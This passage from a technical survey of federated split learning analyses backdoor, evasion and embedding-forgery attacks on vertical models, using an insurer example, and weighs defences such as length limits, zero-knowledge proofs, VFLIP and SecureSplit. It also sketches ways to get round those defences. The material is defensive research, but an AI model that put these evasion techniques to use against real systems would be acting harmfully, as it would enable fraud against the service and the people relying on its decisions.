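which contributes only 0.5 to the score. Multiplying it by 5 restores the full contribution of 2.5. In VILLAIN, by contrast, wrong guesses weaken the link while the top model is learning it, and the client cannot easily repair that later.

The attack's success rate fell as the number of clients grew, to 71 per cent with 28 clients on MNIST and to 54 per cent with 32 clients on CINIC-10. It also depended on how much the top model relied on the attacker's embeddings. When the attacker's bottom model learned at a hundredth of the other clients' rate, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85 to 2.5 per cent.

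A client can exploit this dependence. In another CIFAR-10 test, raising the attacker's learning rate to 100 times that of the other clients increased the success rate from 51 to 98 per cent. A client that does this is no longer training honestly, but the server cannot see its learning rate.

### Eight existing defences

Liu and colleagues tried eight existing defences and one of their own. The table gives success rates for the four defences they tested individually with four clients.

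| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.97% | 86.06% | 85.08% | 88.54% |
| Marvell | 80.30% | 81.49% | 77.51% | 80.47% |
| Confusional autoencoder | 86.04% | 78.69% | 84.54% | 88.63% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 89.81% | 86.72% | 84.45% | 90.62% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 91.52% | 84.27% | 84.13% | 88.21% |

Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 even without a defence, so most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much.

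Defences against backdoors had almost no effect on this attack. Adversarial Neuron Pruning deletes neurons that may carry an implanted backdoor, but here the attacker relies on the neurons that recognise genuine members of the target class. Deleting those would stop the insurer from approving real customers. Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to isolate poisoned training samples, but this attack adds none.

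The third defence in this group monitors how each client's embeddings change from one pass through the training data to the next. It worked well against VILLAIN and the two other trigger-based attacks in the comparison, because a newly added trigger changes the embeddings. The triggerless attacker changes nothing until monitoring has ended, so the defence has no change to detect.

**Defences against label inference** had slightly more effect. Marvell, from the 2021 paper *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, adds noise to the gradients to hide the labels while damaging the model as little as possible. According to Liu and colleagues, it makes the system rely more on the top model, so the client's embeddings reveal less about the labels. The confusional autoencoder replaces each label with a mixture of classes, which makes the labels look more alike. The bottom models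 still have to learn to separate the classes, and the attack requires only that separation.

The general defences were gradient clipping, gradient compression and differential privacy. Strong compression helped against VILLAIN but did little to stop the triggerless attack. Differential privacy weakened the triggerless attack by making the embeddings less informative, but longer training could make up for this. Steps that restore the model's accuracy therefore tend to restore the attack as well.

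### A limit on the length of the vector

Liu and colleagues propose the ninth defence themselves, which checks embeddings while the model is in use. Once training has settled, the server records the length of the longest embedding from each client. If a later embedding is longer than that client's record, the server treats it as an attack and replaces it.

The check cut the attack's success rate to 0.08 per cent on MNIST and 6.55 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The attack still succeeded 36.47 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62.78 per cent on CINIC-10, which are harder datasets. Liu and colleagues explain that embeddings of complex data are more spread out and often longer, so an amplified vector stands out less.

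A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the target class has a centre of length 1 and its embeddings have total variance $s^2$ around it. The average squared length of an honest embedding is then $1 + s^2$. If the attacker uses an amplification factor of 3 and noise with half the usual standard deviation, the amount Liu and colleagues recommend, the average is $9 + s^2/4$. The table gives the square roots of these averages.

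| Spread within the class | Typical honest length | Typical attack length |
|---|---|---|
| Small, $s = 0.5$ | 1.12 | 3.01 |
| Large, $s = 3$ | 3.16 | 3.35 |

The attacker's vector is almost three times as long as a typical honest one when the spread is small, but only slightly longer than average when the spread is large. In that case, the longest honest embedding among thousands could easily be longer.

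The attacker can also work out the limit, because it sent every embedding that the server used to set it. It could then choose the largest amplification factor that stays below the limit. Without amplification, the centre always passes, because an average cannot be longer than the longest vector that went into it:

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_i \lVert e_i \rVert .$$

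The length check can miss an attack because the score depends on direction as well as length. In the insurer's model, the embeddings of the rejected applicant, $(-1, 0.5)$, and the approved customer, $(1, -0.5)$, are both about 1.12 long, but they point in opposite directions and contribute $-2.5$ and $2.5$ to the score. The check would also miss the earlier VILLAIN example, where the fraudulent vector, $(0, -0.5)$, was less than half as long as the honest one.

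A stricter limit would catch more attacks but also replace more honest embeddings. Zhao and colleagues found that another attack's vectors stayed within the maximum honest length but still stood out against the 99th percentile of honest lengths. With that percentile as its limit, the insurer would wrongly flag about one honest applicant in a hundred. Liu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for their own check.

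### Backdoor or evasion?

Liu and colleagues call their method a "triggerless backdoor", but it fits NIST's category of evasion better, because the model works as intended and the client only manipulates its input. The name matters because it suggests defences that search for an implanted link.

A close relative is the "adversarial dominating input", which Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, define as an input from one client that fixes the prediction almost regardless of what the other clients send. An ordinary adversarial example might change the decision for one applicant and fail when the clinic's data change. A dominating input $x_A^*$ has to work for nearly all of the clinic's records. In the tests, it counted as dominating if

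$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_A^*, x_B^i) = t\big] \ge 0.95,$$

where $F$ is the whole model, $x_B^i$ is the other client's data for person $i$, and the sum counts how often the prediction is the target class $t$.

In the attack by Pang and colleagues, the attacker alters the client's raw data and lets the bottom model produce the embedding. The attacker estimates which changes would help by having a few accomplices submit data to the other client and observing the predictions. About 20 such samples were enough on MNIST. The attacker may want money as well as control over the result. If the server pays clients according to their influence on each prediction, a client that dominates takes most of the reward.

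The table shows how often honest inputs already dominated, and how often the attacker could make an input dominate while keeping changes within each feature's normal variation.

| Dataset | Honest inputs that dominate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 25.0% | 54.1% |
| Vehicle | 0.86% | 87.1% |
| NUS-WIDE (images with text) | 0.00% | 40.0% |
| MNIST | 0.87% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.63% | 91.3% |

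The Credit figure is high partly because the task has only two classes, so many honest inputs lead to the same answer whatever the other client sends. An insurer that treated dominance as proof of fraud would wrongly flag good customers, as STRIP did. Pang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the altered inputs from honest ones, and it scored 0.54, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

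*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) places this attack in the same family as one by Qiu and colleagues, which optimises a change to the embedding. The paper also considers an attacker who can corrupt several clients and must find out by trial and error which have the most influence. Liu and colleagues' method is simpler than all of these because it needs only an average of embeddings that the client already has, without optimisation or predictions from the server.

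### Why checking one vector is not enough

The length check might seem to need only a better measure, such as one that also considers direction. But no test that looks only at the vector can solve the problem. Suppose that the wearables firm skips the averaging and sends the genuine embedding of a randomly chosen approved customer in place of the applicant's. For any such test,

$$\Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{fraud}) = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{honest approved customer}),$$

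because the test receives the same vectors in both cases. If the insurer accepts false alarms for 1 per cent of its approved customers, it catches 1 per cent of the frauds. Qiu and colleagues' replay attack works in this way.

The insurer can do slightly better by using its records. It could notice an exact copy of an earlier embedding, although a little noise would hide the copying. It could also compare an existing customer's new embedding with the one from training, but a new applicant has no earlier embedding.

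Checks on single vectors still help by stopping the attacker from sending extreme ones. In the example with three other clients, a firm that had to stay within the honest range could contribute at most 2.5, and the insurer would still turn the applicant down. These checks help less when there are fewer clients.

The insurer needs other information about a person to catch a plausible vector sent for the wrong one. The other clients can provide some, because their embeddings describe the same applicant. Zhao and colleagues see the ability to compare clients' embeddings as an advantage that the server has over any single client. Liu and colleagues are sceptical, because clients may collude and differences in their data and bottom models leave no common standard for comparison.

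### Proving where an embedding came from

The insurer could instead ask the wearables firm to prove that it computed the embedding from the applicant's record with the agreed bottom model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a typical use, in which a customer sends an input $x$ to a company and gets back a prediction $\hat{y}$ with a proof that $f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$. The customer knows $x$ and $\hat{y}$ but not the model's parameters $\theta$.

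In the insurance case, the firm wants to keep both the record and the parameters secret. A proof that *some* record produces the embedding would be useless, because the firm could use an approved customer's record. It would first have to publish commitments, which are like sealed envelopes that fix a value without revealing it. Let $C_j$ be the commitment to applicant $j$'s record and $C_\theta$ the commitment to the bottom model. The firm then proves that it knows $x_j$ and $\theta$ such that

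$$e = f(x_j; \theta), \qquad \mathrm{Com}(x_j) = C_j, \qquad \mathrm{Com}(\theta) = C_\theta .$$

Liu and colleagues' attack would fail this test because the applicant's committed record does not produce the vector that the firm sends. Qiu and colleagues' replay attack and VILLAIN's embedding trigger would also fail.

Existing systems cover only parts of this. *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (2020) uses zero-knowledge proofs to check each client's computations even if all the other clients collude, but it applies to decision trees, not neural networks. Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, address neural networks and note that a server now has to accept a client's vectors without proof that they come from the agreed model and real data. However, the calculation that their proof checks is

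$$W' = W + K \cdot U,$$

an update to the numbers at the layer where the client's part of the network meets the server's. This does not show that the client's network turned a particular record into a particular embedding. Against false inputs, Alaa and colleagues suggest giving honest participants some validated samples that the attackers do not know about. A client that behaves honestly until the model is in use would not be caught by samples used in training.

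*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) considers a different form of split learning, in which clients hold data on different people and take turns training the same model. Each client inspects recent versions of its part of the model, discards the most suspicious one and proves that it followed the procedure. The attack success rate fell below 6 per cent, and the extra work took less than ten seconds even when the client's part had a million parameters. The wearables firm's bottom model would pass such an inspection, because Liu and colleagues' attacker never tampers with it.

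Proving every prediction may also be too slow. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) proposes audits assisted by an independent third party, in which the server validates as many embeddings as it can without delaying predictions. If the insurer audits a random share $q$ of requests and every audit is reliable, a client escapes detection in $n$ frauds with probability $(1-q)^n$. If the insurer audits 10 per cent of requests, the client has a 90 per cent chance of getting away with one fraud but only a 12 per cent chance of getting away with 20. Audits are therefore more likely to catch a firm that sells approvals regularly than one that arranges a single approval as a favour.

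Secure hardware is another option. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can produce an attestation, a signed report on the program it is running. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the report typically includes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the code and a signature made with a key the hardware maker has endorsed. *ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) uses such reports to trace how data providers process their data during federated training. A similar system could run the wearables firm's bottom model and report hashes of the model, the record and the embedding. The insurer would then have to trust the hardware, and *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) warns that researchers have reported several successful attacks on such hardware.

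Neither proofs nor attestation can show that the record is true. The firm could change the applicant's step counts before committing to them and then run the agreed model honestly. Pang and colleagues' attack would pass for this reason, as would the BadVFL attacks, which put their triggers in the raw data. To rule this out, the insurer would need evidence from the data's source, such as a signature that the wearable device adds to each measurement. That is harder for the clinic, where staff enter much of the data by hand.

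## Comparing one client's embedding with the others': VFLIP

An insurer that cannot verify a client's records can still check whether the embeddings it receives are consistent with each other. If the clinic's embedding is typical of seriously ill people and the wearables firm's is typical of marathon runners, something may be wrong with one of them. VFLIP, a defence that Cho and colleagues published in 2024, makes this comparison while the model is in use. It removes embeddings that are inconsistent with the others and uses the remaining ones to fill in replacements.

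### Two earlier methods: RVFR and CoPur

*RVFR*, by Liu, Xie and colleagues, repaired embeddings before VFLIP did, in 2021. It used an autoencoder, a network that learns which embeddings normally occur together by squeezing its input through a narrow middle layer and trying to reproduce it. The server first trains with each client separately, so that a dishonest client cannot influence the others. It then trains the autoencoder in a way that discounts a small share of corrupted records, repairs all the embeddings, and trains the top model on the repaired versions. On NUS-WIDE with four clients, this reduced a backdoor's success rate from 49 to 4 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points.

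A year later, Liu, Xie and colleagues, in *CoPur*, considered attacks that begin only after honest training. Let $h_i$ be the embedding that the server receives from client $i$. CoPur looks for a repaired set $l$ that the autoencoder, with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, can reproduce exactly:

$$\min_{l} \sum_i \lVert h_i - l_i \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E(l)) = l .$$

CoPur adds up the lengths of the changes to the clients' embeddings, rather than the squares of those lengths, which favours a solution that changes one client's embedding a lot over one that changes every client's a little. On NUS-WIDE, an attacker with full access to the top model reduced accuracy to 4.5 per cent, and CoPur restored it to 83.7 per cent.

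Both methods have been proven to recover the true embeddings under certain conditions. One condition is that fewer than half of the clients are corrupt, so neither proof covers the case where one of two clients is corrupt.

RVFR is therefore arguably the first backdoor defence for vertical federated learning, although Cho and colleagues describe VFLIP as the first. But RVFR's designers tested it only on a trigger in the raw data, two years before VILLAIN put one in the embeddings.

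### Why an embedding with a trigger stands out

Because clients cannot change labels, the server receives the wearables firm's trigger during training alongside clinic embeddings typical of approved customers. Once the model is in use, the firm adds the trigger for people the insurer would otherwise reject. The clinic's embeddings of those people look different, and the server has rarely received the trigger alongside embeddings like these.

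The insurer doesn't need clean training data for this, because if some of the stored embeddings contain a trigger, the autoencoder only learns to associate the trigger with approved customers.

### The algorithm

For $N$ clients, VFLIP works as follows:

1. The server stores the embeddings that clients send in the last pass through the training data and puts all the numbers on a common scale.
2. It trains a masked autoencoder, which receives part of its input and fills in the rest. Two exercises alternate. In one, the network predicts a client's embedding from all the others together. In the other, it predicts the embedding from that of a single other client.
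3. For each new applicant, the server predicts client $i$'s embedding from client $j$'s alone, for every pair of clients, and measures the error $s_{j \to i} = \lVert \hat{e}_{j \to i} - e_i \rVert$.
4. Client $i$'s embedding gets one vote against it for each $j$ with $s_{j \to i} > \mu_i + \rho\,\sigma_i$. Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors for client $i$ on the training data, and $\rho$ sets how strict the check is. Cho and colleagues used 2 on four datasets and 2.5 on the fifth.
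5. The server removes every embedding with more than $N/2$ votes.
6. It feeds the remaining embeddings to the autoencoder, which outputs a complete new set for all $N$ clients. The top model makes its prediction from this set.

For the rejected applicant in the earlier example, ignoring the rescaling, the autoencoder might predict $(-0.8, 0.4)$ for the wearables firm from the clinic's embedding. If errors for the firm averaged 0.4 in training with a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit at $\rho = 2$ is 0.8. The firm's honest embedding, $(-1, 0.5)$, is 0.22 away from the prediction. With the trigger, the firm sends $(0, -0.5)$, which is 1.20 away, so it exceeds the limit and gets a vote.

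A weakness of VFLIP is that it sets one limit per client rather than one per pair. Suppose the insurer has two more clients, a pharmacy chain and a bank. The clinic and the pharmacy each predict the firm's embedding with a typical error of 1, the bank's typical error is 4, and each error varies by 0.2. Together, the errors have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.43, which puts the limit at 4.86. The clinic's error would have to reach almost five times its usual size to produce a vote. A separate limit for each pair would avoid this.

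### Counting the votes

An embedding can get at most $N - 1$ votes, because the server does not compare it with itself.

| Clients | Most votes possible | Votes needed for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 |

If the clinic and the wearables firm were the only clients, the insurer could never remove an embedding. This is hard to avoid, because the insurer cannot tell which of two embeddings is false just from the fact that they disagree.

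With four clients the vote must be unanimous, so a single partner whose data contain little information about the applicant can let a fraudulent embedding through. If each comparison flags a fraudulent embedding 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the server removes it in $0.9^3$, or 73 per cent, of cases. With eight clients and one attacker, five votes out of seven are enough, and the figure rises to 97 per cent.

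Collusion lowers the chance of removing a malicious embedding again. If three of the eight clients are attackers, they can send embeddings that fit one another, so the five votes needed to remove one must come from all five honest clients. The chance of that is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. The five-vote rule also protects honest clients, because three attackers can cause at most three votes against an honest embedding.

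### Every prediction goes through the autoencoder

In the last step of the algorithm, the top model always receives the autoencoder's output instead of the embeddings that the clients sent, even when no embedding gets a vote.

VILLAIN's attacker can weaken the trigger until the altered embedding looks normal enough to pass the vote. Cho and colleagues varied the trigger's strength from 0.1 to 4.5 and found that VFLIP still worked against weak triggers, which they attribute to the rebuilding.

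The training exercises suggest why. In both, the network has to predict an embedding it was not given, so training doesn't reward it for copying a client's own numbers to the output. Its output for the wearables firm probably depends heavily on the other clients, and a small trigger doesn't reach it.

Genuine information can get lost in the same way. If the firm knows something about an applicant that can't be inferred from anyone else's data, the autoencoder hasn't been trained to preserve it. Even for an ordinary applicant, the autoencoder receives all $N$ embeddings at once, whereas at least one was always missing in training. VFLIP also passes the result to a top model trained on the original embeddings, while RVFR and CoPur train theirs on the autoencoder's output.

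The drop in clean accuracy with VFLIP depends on how much information the clients' data share. Strips of one photograph share a great deal, but companies usually work together because each knows something the others don't. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, clean accuracy with VFLIP fell steeply on all five naturally divided datasets, two of which have only two clients.

### Results from VFLIP's designers

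Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP against VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack of Xuan and colleagues. They report that it lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4 to 7.57 per cent. Their results for a single attacker average about 79 per cent without VFLIP and 7 per cent with it. The table shows success rates without and with VFLIP for attackers who know the labels.

| Dataset | VILLAIN, 1 attacker of 4 | BadVFL, 1 attacker of 4 | VILLAIN, 3 attackers of 8 | BadVFL, 3 attackers of 8 |
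|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 3% | 98% → 6% | 100% → 6% | 99% → 8% |
| CINIC-10 | 100% → 2% | 99% → 5% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 5% |
| ImageNette | 97% → 2% | 92% → 4% | 100% → 3% | 99% → 3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 100% → 6% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 8% | 100% → 14% |
| Bank Marketing | 100% → 9% | 92% → 13% | 100% → 17% | 100% → 18% |

No other defence in the comparison performed nearly as well. VFLIP also remained effective when the attacker poisoned up to 90 per cent of the target class. It works against BadVFL too, because the server compares only the embeddings it receives, so it doesn't matter whether the client put its trigger in the embeddings or in the raw data.

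Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points with four clients, averaged over the attacks on each dataset. With eight clients, three of them dishonest, it fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points.

The attack succeeded most often on NUS-WIDE and Bank Marketing. In these datasets, clients hold different columns or different kinds of data rather than pieces of one picture, so one client's embedding is probably harder to predict from the others'. These datasets also have the fewest classes, five and two respectively, so some of the remaining successes may be ordinary misclassifications into the target class.

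Cho and colleagues did not measure recovered accuracy. This hardly matters on Bank Marketing, which has only two classes, so the model predicts the correct class when an attack fails. On CIFAR-10, even with an attack success rate of 3 per cent, the model could still often predict one of the eight classes that are neither the attacker's target nor the correct answer.

### Poisoning the autoencoder

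A client that knows about VFLIP can try to corrupt the embeddings used to train the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues tested an attack in which the client also adds its trigger to some customers outside the target class during the last pass through the training data. The autoencoder then learns that the trigger can appear next to any kind of clinic embedding, and the mismatch disappears.

Poisoning customers labelled "reject" weakens the backdoor because the top model is still learning. As the attacker raised the share of such customers, the success rate against VFLIP increased slightly, but the success rate against an undefended model dropped sharply, so the backdoor failed before VFLIP's autoencoder did.

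The result depends on the server training the top model on the same embeddings that it stores for the autoencoder. If the insurer collected the autoencoder's embeddings in a separate pass after training, the firm could poison the autoencoder without weakening its backdoor.

A client could also make its own embeddings harder to predict. The limit for the wearables firm is calculated from the errors on the firm's own embeddings, so the firm could raise it by adding noise to them in the last pass. In the two-number example, doubling both the average error and its standard deviation raises the limit from 0.8 to 1.6. The embedding with the trigger has an error of 1.20, so it would no longer get a vote against it. The rebuilding step would still offer some protection. Cho and colleagues did not try this attack.

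Zhao and colleagues count VFLIP among the defences that rely on clean reference embeddings, "explicitly or implicitly". VFLIP doesn't explicitly require them, since Cho and colleagues deliberately trained its autoencoder on poisoned data. But it does need the trigger to have stayed with the target class in that last pass, which only the attacker controls.

### A less favourable re-test

*ProtoGuard-SL* compares VFLIP with a newer defence. The table gives the range over three attacks: VILLAIN, BadVFL and the attack by He and colleagues that replaces the whole embedding.

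| Dataset | Success without a defence | Success with VFLIP | Clean accuracy without a defence | Clean accuracy with VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89–95% | 28–35% | 77–80% | 65–72% |
| SVHN | 94–95% | 27–33% | 78–83% | 69–76% |
| Bank Marketing | 90–95% | 35–39% | 82–84% | 69–73% |

VFLIP still stopped more of the attacks than pruning or differential privacy did, but roughly a third of them succeeded, and clean accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points.

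Both papers used four clients, one of them dishonest, and similar top models. For images, Cho and colleagues used a large convolutional network as the bottom model, while *ProtoGuard-SL* used four fully connected layers. This difference cannot fully explain the papers' different results, because both used four fully connected layers on Bank Marketing, and VILLAIN's success rate with VFLIP was still 39 per cent in one and 6 to 9 per cent in the other. The trigger in *ProtoGuard-SL* was weaker, which makes it harder to detect, but Cho and colleagues found that VFLIP worked against weak triggers.

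Bank Marketing has only two classes, so part of the 39 per cent may be ordinary errors that the rebuilt embeddings cause. On CIFAR-10, ordinary errors are spread over nine wrong classes, so they could explain only a few points of the 35 per cent.

Differences in how the autoencoder was trained may also explain the gap between the two sets of results. Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP with each of its two training tasks alone. On ImageNette, when the network was trained only to predict an embedding from all the others together, clean accuracy was between 25 and 41 per cent, compared with 70 to 73 per cent when it was trained on both tasks. A method this sensitive to training can easily do worse when another team implements it. Each team also had more reason to tune its own defence than a rival's, so the true performance in these settings may well lie between the two sets of results.

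### Would VFLIP catch a replaced embedding?

VFLIP's check does not require a trigger. If the wearables firm trains honestly and later sends an approved customer's embedding in place of a rejected applicant's, that embedding should clash with the clinic's in the same way. The autoencoder also learns only from genuine combinations of embeddings, because the attacker leaves the training data alone. Amplifying the vector, as the triggerless attack does, should make the prediction error larger.

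The closest test is in *RIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024), which comes from largely the same team and adapts VFLIP's check to attacks that begin after training. One of these, LR-BA, resembles the triggerless attack. The client uses some labelled examples to train a small model that predicts labels from the client's embeddings. It averages the embeddings that this model most confidently places in the target class, then adjusts the average to maximise the model's confidence in that class. A second attack reverses the sign of the client's honest embedding and makes it longer, which is meant to cause a wrong answer, no matter which one.

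They report that the adapted check resisted both attacks on five datasets, with four and with eight clients, while CoPur failed against LR-BA in most cases. CoPur searches for a plausible set of embeddings close to those it received, and a forged vector typical of the target class may already be close to plausible. With a single attacker, accuracy on manipulated samples was on average 18 times as high as without a defence. This ratio is hard to interpret because it could mean a rise from 1 to 18 per cent or from 5 to 90 per cent.

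Nobody has yet reported testing VFLIP against the triggerless attack. Liu and colleagues did not include it among the nine defences they tested, although it had been available for more than a year.

The insurance example suggests that the outcome would depend on the partners. Suppose the bank's data contain no information about how active a person is. The autoencoder's best prediction from the bank's embedding is then the wearables firm's embedding for a typical customer, which is something like $(0.8, -0.4)$ because most customers are approved. The table shows the errors for the rejected applicant.

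| What the firm sends | Error when predicting from the clinic | Error when predicting from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| True embedding, $(-1, 0.5)$ | 0.22 | 2.01 |
| With VILLAIN's trigger, $(0, -0.5)$ | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| An approved customer's embedding, $(1, -0.5)$ | 2.01 | 0.22 |

The forged embedding fits the bank's data better than the true one does. With four clients, the server needs votes from all three others to flag an embedding, so without the bank's vote the forged embedding would get through to the rebuilding step.

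The firm could also choose which customers to forge embeddings for. Someone who is in good health on paper but hardly ever moves has clinic, pharmacy and bank records much like those of an approved customer. The autoencoder would then predict an "approve" embedding for the firm from all three partners' embeddings, and a forged one would pass. If the firm sent an honest embedding for this person, it would not match the prediction. The server might replace it with the prediction, and the insurer would lose the one piece of information it had recruited the firm to provide.

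## Filtering embeddings during training: SecureSplit, ProtoGuard-SL and FILTER

VFLIP checks for mismatches between clients once the model is in use. The insurer could also compare customers with one another during training and leave out suspicious embeddings before the top model learns from them. SecureSplit, ProtoGuard-SL and FILTER, three defences from 2026, do this. They apply the idea behind activation clustering and spectral signatures to the embeddings the server receives.

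### Why robust averaging transfers poorly

Horizontal federated learning already has rules for ignoring dishonest clients. Every client sends an update to the same model, so the server can compare the updates number by number. If five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5 to one weight, one rule, the trimmed mean, drops the largest and the smallest and averages the rest, which gives 0.23. Another rule, Multi-Krum, measures how far each client's whole update is from its nearest neighbours and averages the updates with the smallest distances.

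Cho and colleagues point out that embeddings are hard to compare in this way, because each client computes them from different features. For the rejected applicant in the earlier example, the wearables firm sends $(-1, 0.5)$ and the clinic sends $(0.5, -0.5)$. The first number might depend on daily steps in the firm's embedding and on blood pressure in the clinic's, so the gap between $-1$ and $0.5$ is not a sign that either client is dishonest.

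*SecureSplit* tests both rules on embeddings by comparing customers instead of clients. Its trimmed mean removes the most extreme values at each position, and its Multi-Krum keeps the combined embeddings that lie closest to their neighbours. The table gives the success rates that *SecureSplit* reports for VILLAIN, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CINIC-10 | ImageNette |
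|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% (84%) | 92% (97%) | 73% (65%) | 77% (71%) |
| Trimmed mean | 57% (83%) | 72% (91%) | 49% (55%) | 57% (54%) |
| Multi-Krum | 48% (77%) | 59% (87%) | 45% (49%) | 49% (47%) |

About half of the attacks still succeeded, and Multi-Krum lowered clean accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Both rules remove extreme embeddings, so they can discard the embedding of an honest customer with unusual records and may keep one that carries VILLAIN's trigger. When three of eight clients were attackers, between 79 and 95 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded despite the two rules.

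### SecureSplit

SecureSplit also compares customers, but it reshapes their embeddings first. In each training round, the server joins the clients' embeddings into one vector per customer and takes these steps:

1. It compresses each vector to two numbers with UMAP, an algorithm that draws a map of the data on which similar samples stay close together.
2. It expands the two numbers back to the original length with a polynomial kernel, which adds non-linear combinations of them.
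3. It computes the coordinate-wise median $\Lambda$ of the expanded vectors, meaning the median of all the first numbers, then of all the second numbers, and so on.
4. It finds $R$, the smallest distance from $\Lambda$ within which at least half of the vectors lie.
5. It widens this radius and trains only on the vectors inside it.

The wider radius is

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R,$$

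where $\sigma$ is the variance of the expanded vectors and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default. With a variance close to zero, the radius grows by two thirds. With a variance of 1 it grows by 40 per cent, and with a variance of 8.5 by only 10 per cent. The reasoning is that poisoned embeddings increase the variance, so the server should be stricter when the variance is high.

Without the reshaping, a trigger from one client is hard to notice in the joined vector. Suppose each of four clients sends 64 uncorrelated numbers with a variance of 1. The squared distance of an honest customer from the centre is typically 256. VILLAIN's default trigger adds about 10 to the squared distance, so the distance itself grows by only 2 per cent. If the server measured only the attacker's 64 numbers, the distance would grow by 8 per cent.

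SecureSplit applied the same filter at each stage. The table shows VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Vectors the server filters | With radius $R$ | With the wider radius |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 61% (78%) | 67% (81%) |
| After compression | 49% (80%) | 52% (83%) |
| After expansion | 4% (82%) | 6% (85%) |

Nearly all of the benefit appears after the expansion, which is surprising because the server calculates the expanded vectors from just two numbers per customer. The expansion cannot recover information lost in the compression and can only change distances. Squaring, for example, turns the points 1 and 2 into 1 and 4, pushing outlying points farther out. That helps if UMAP has already placed the poisoned samples near the edge of its map. But UMAP mainly preserves which samples are neighbours, and the position of a whole group on the map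 means much less. Replacing UMAP with principal component analysis, a simpler compression method, raised VILLAIN's success rate from 6 to 25 per cent.

The full defence worked well in every main test. The table compares success rates without and with SecureSplit, for one attacker among four clients.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CINIC-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% → 6% | 92% → 2% | 73% → 4% | 77% → 6% |
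| Fu and colleagues' label inference with a fixed trigger | 72% → 5% | 94% → 3% | 67% → 7% | 72% → 7% |
| Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL | 47% → 4% | 70% → 3% | 46% → 9% | 43% → 3% |
| He and colleagues' replacement attack | 72% → 7% | 89% → 4% | 70% → 3% | 65% → 7% |
| Adaptive attack | 79% → 8% | 94% → 5% | 78% → 7% | 78% → 7% |

On ten-class tasks, ordinary classification errors alone would put a few per cent of samples in the target class, so little of the backdoor seems to remain.

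The adaptive attacker knows the whole defence, including the median and the current radius. It uses binary search to find the strongest trigger that keeps the poisoned embedding inside the radius. With three attackers among eight clients, this raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 14 per cent, compared with 39 per cent against VFLIP.

This attacker is unrealistically strong in one respect, because a real client cannot see the other clients' embeddings and so cannot compute the median or the radius. But the attack changes only the trigger's strength, not its pattern. The filter removes vectors that are too far from the median, so a better attack might look for a pattern that moves embeddings towards it.

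*SecureSplit* also reports attack success rates below 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned between 0.5 and 10 per cent of all training embeddings. The upper end of this range is puzzling because each class makes up 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, so a clean-label attacker would have to alter every sample in the target class. A filter that caught them all would leave the server with no further examples of that class.

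Unequal classes could cause a similar problem without any attack, because the filter ignores the labels and uses one centre for all classes. Suppose the insurer approves 80 per cent of its customers, and UMAP puts approved and rejected customers in two separate groups. The median and the radius $R$ then fall within the approved group. If the rejected group is far enough away, the server discards all of it, and the top model can no longer learn whom to reject. The high clean accuracy suggests that this did not happen in the tests, but all four datasets have ten classes of roughly equal size. The insurer could avoid the problem by filtering each class separately.

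### ProtoGuard-SL

ProtoGuard-SL does filter each class separately. For each class $c$, the server computes a prototype $p_c$, the coordinate-wise median of the embeddings $E_k$ with that label. It then describes every sample by its similarity to all the prototypes:

$$v_k = \big[\cos(E_k, p_1),\, \cos(E_k, p_2),\, \dots,\, \cos(E_k, p_C)\big].$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. A typical photograph of a cat might be very similar to the cat prototype, fairly similar to the dog prototype and unlike the lorry prototype. The server takes the median $\mu_c$ of these similarity vectors within each class and gives every sample a deviation score, $s_k = \lVert v_k - \mu_{y_k} \rVert$, where $y_k$ is the sample's label. A high score means the sample is unusual for its class.

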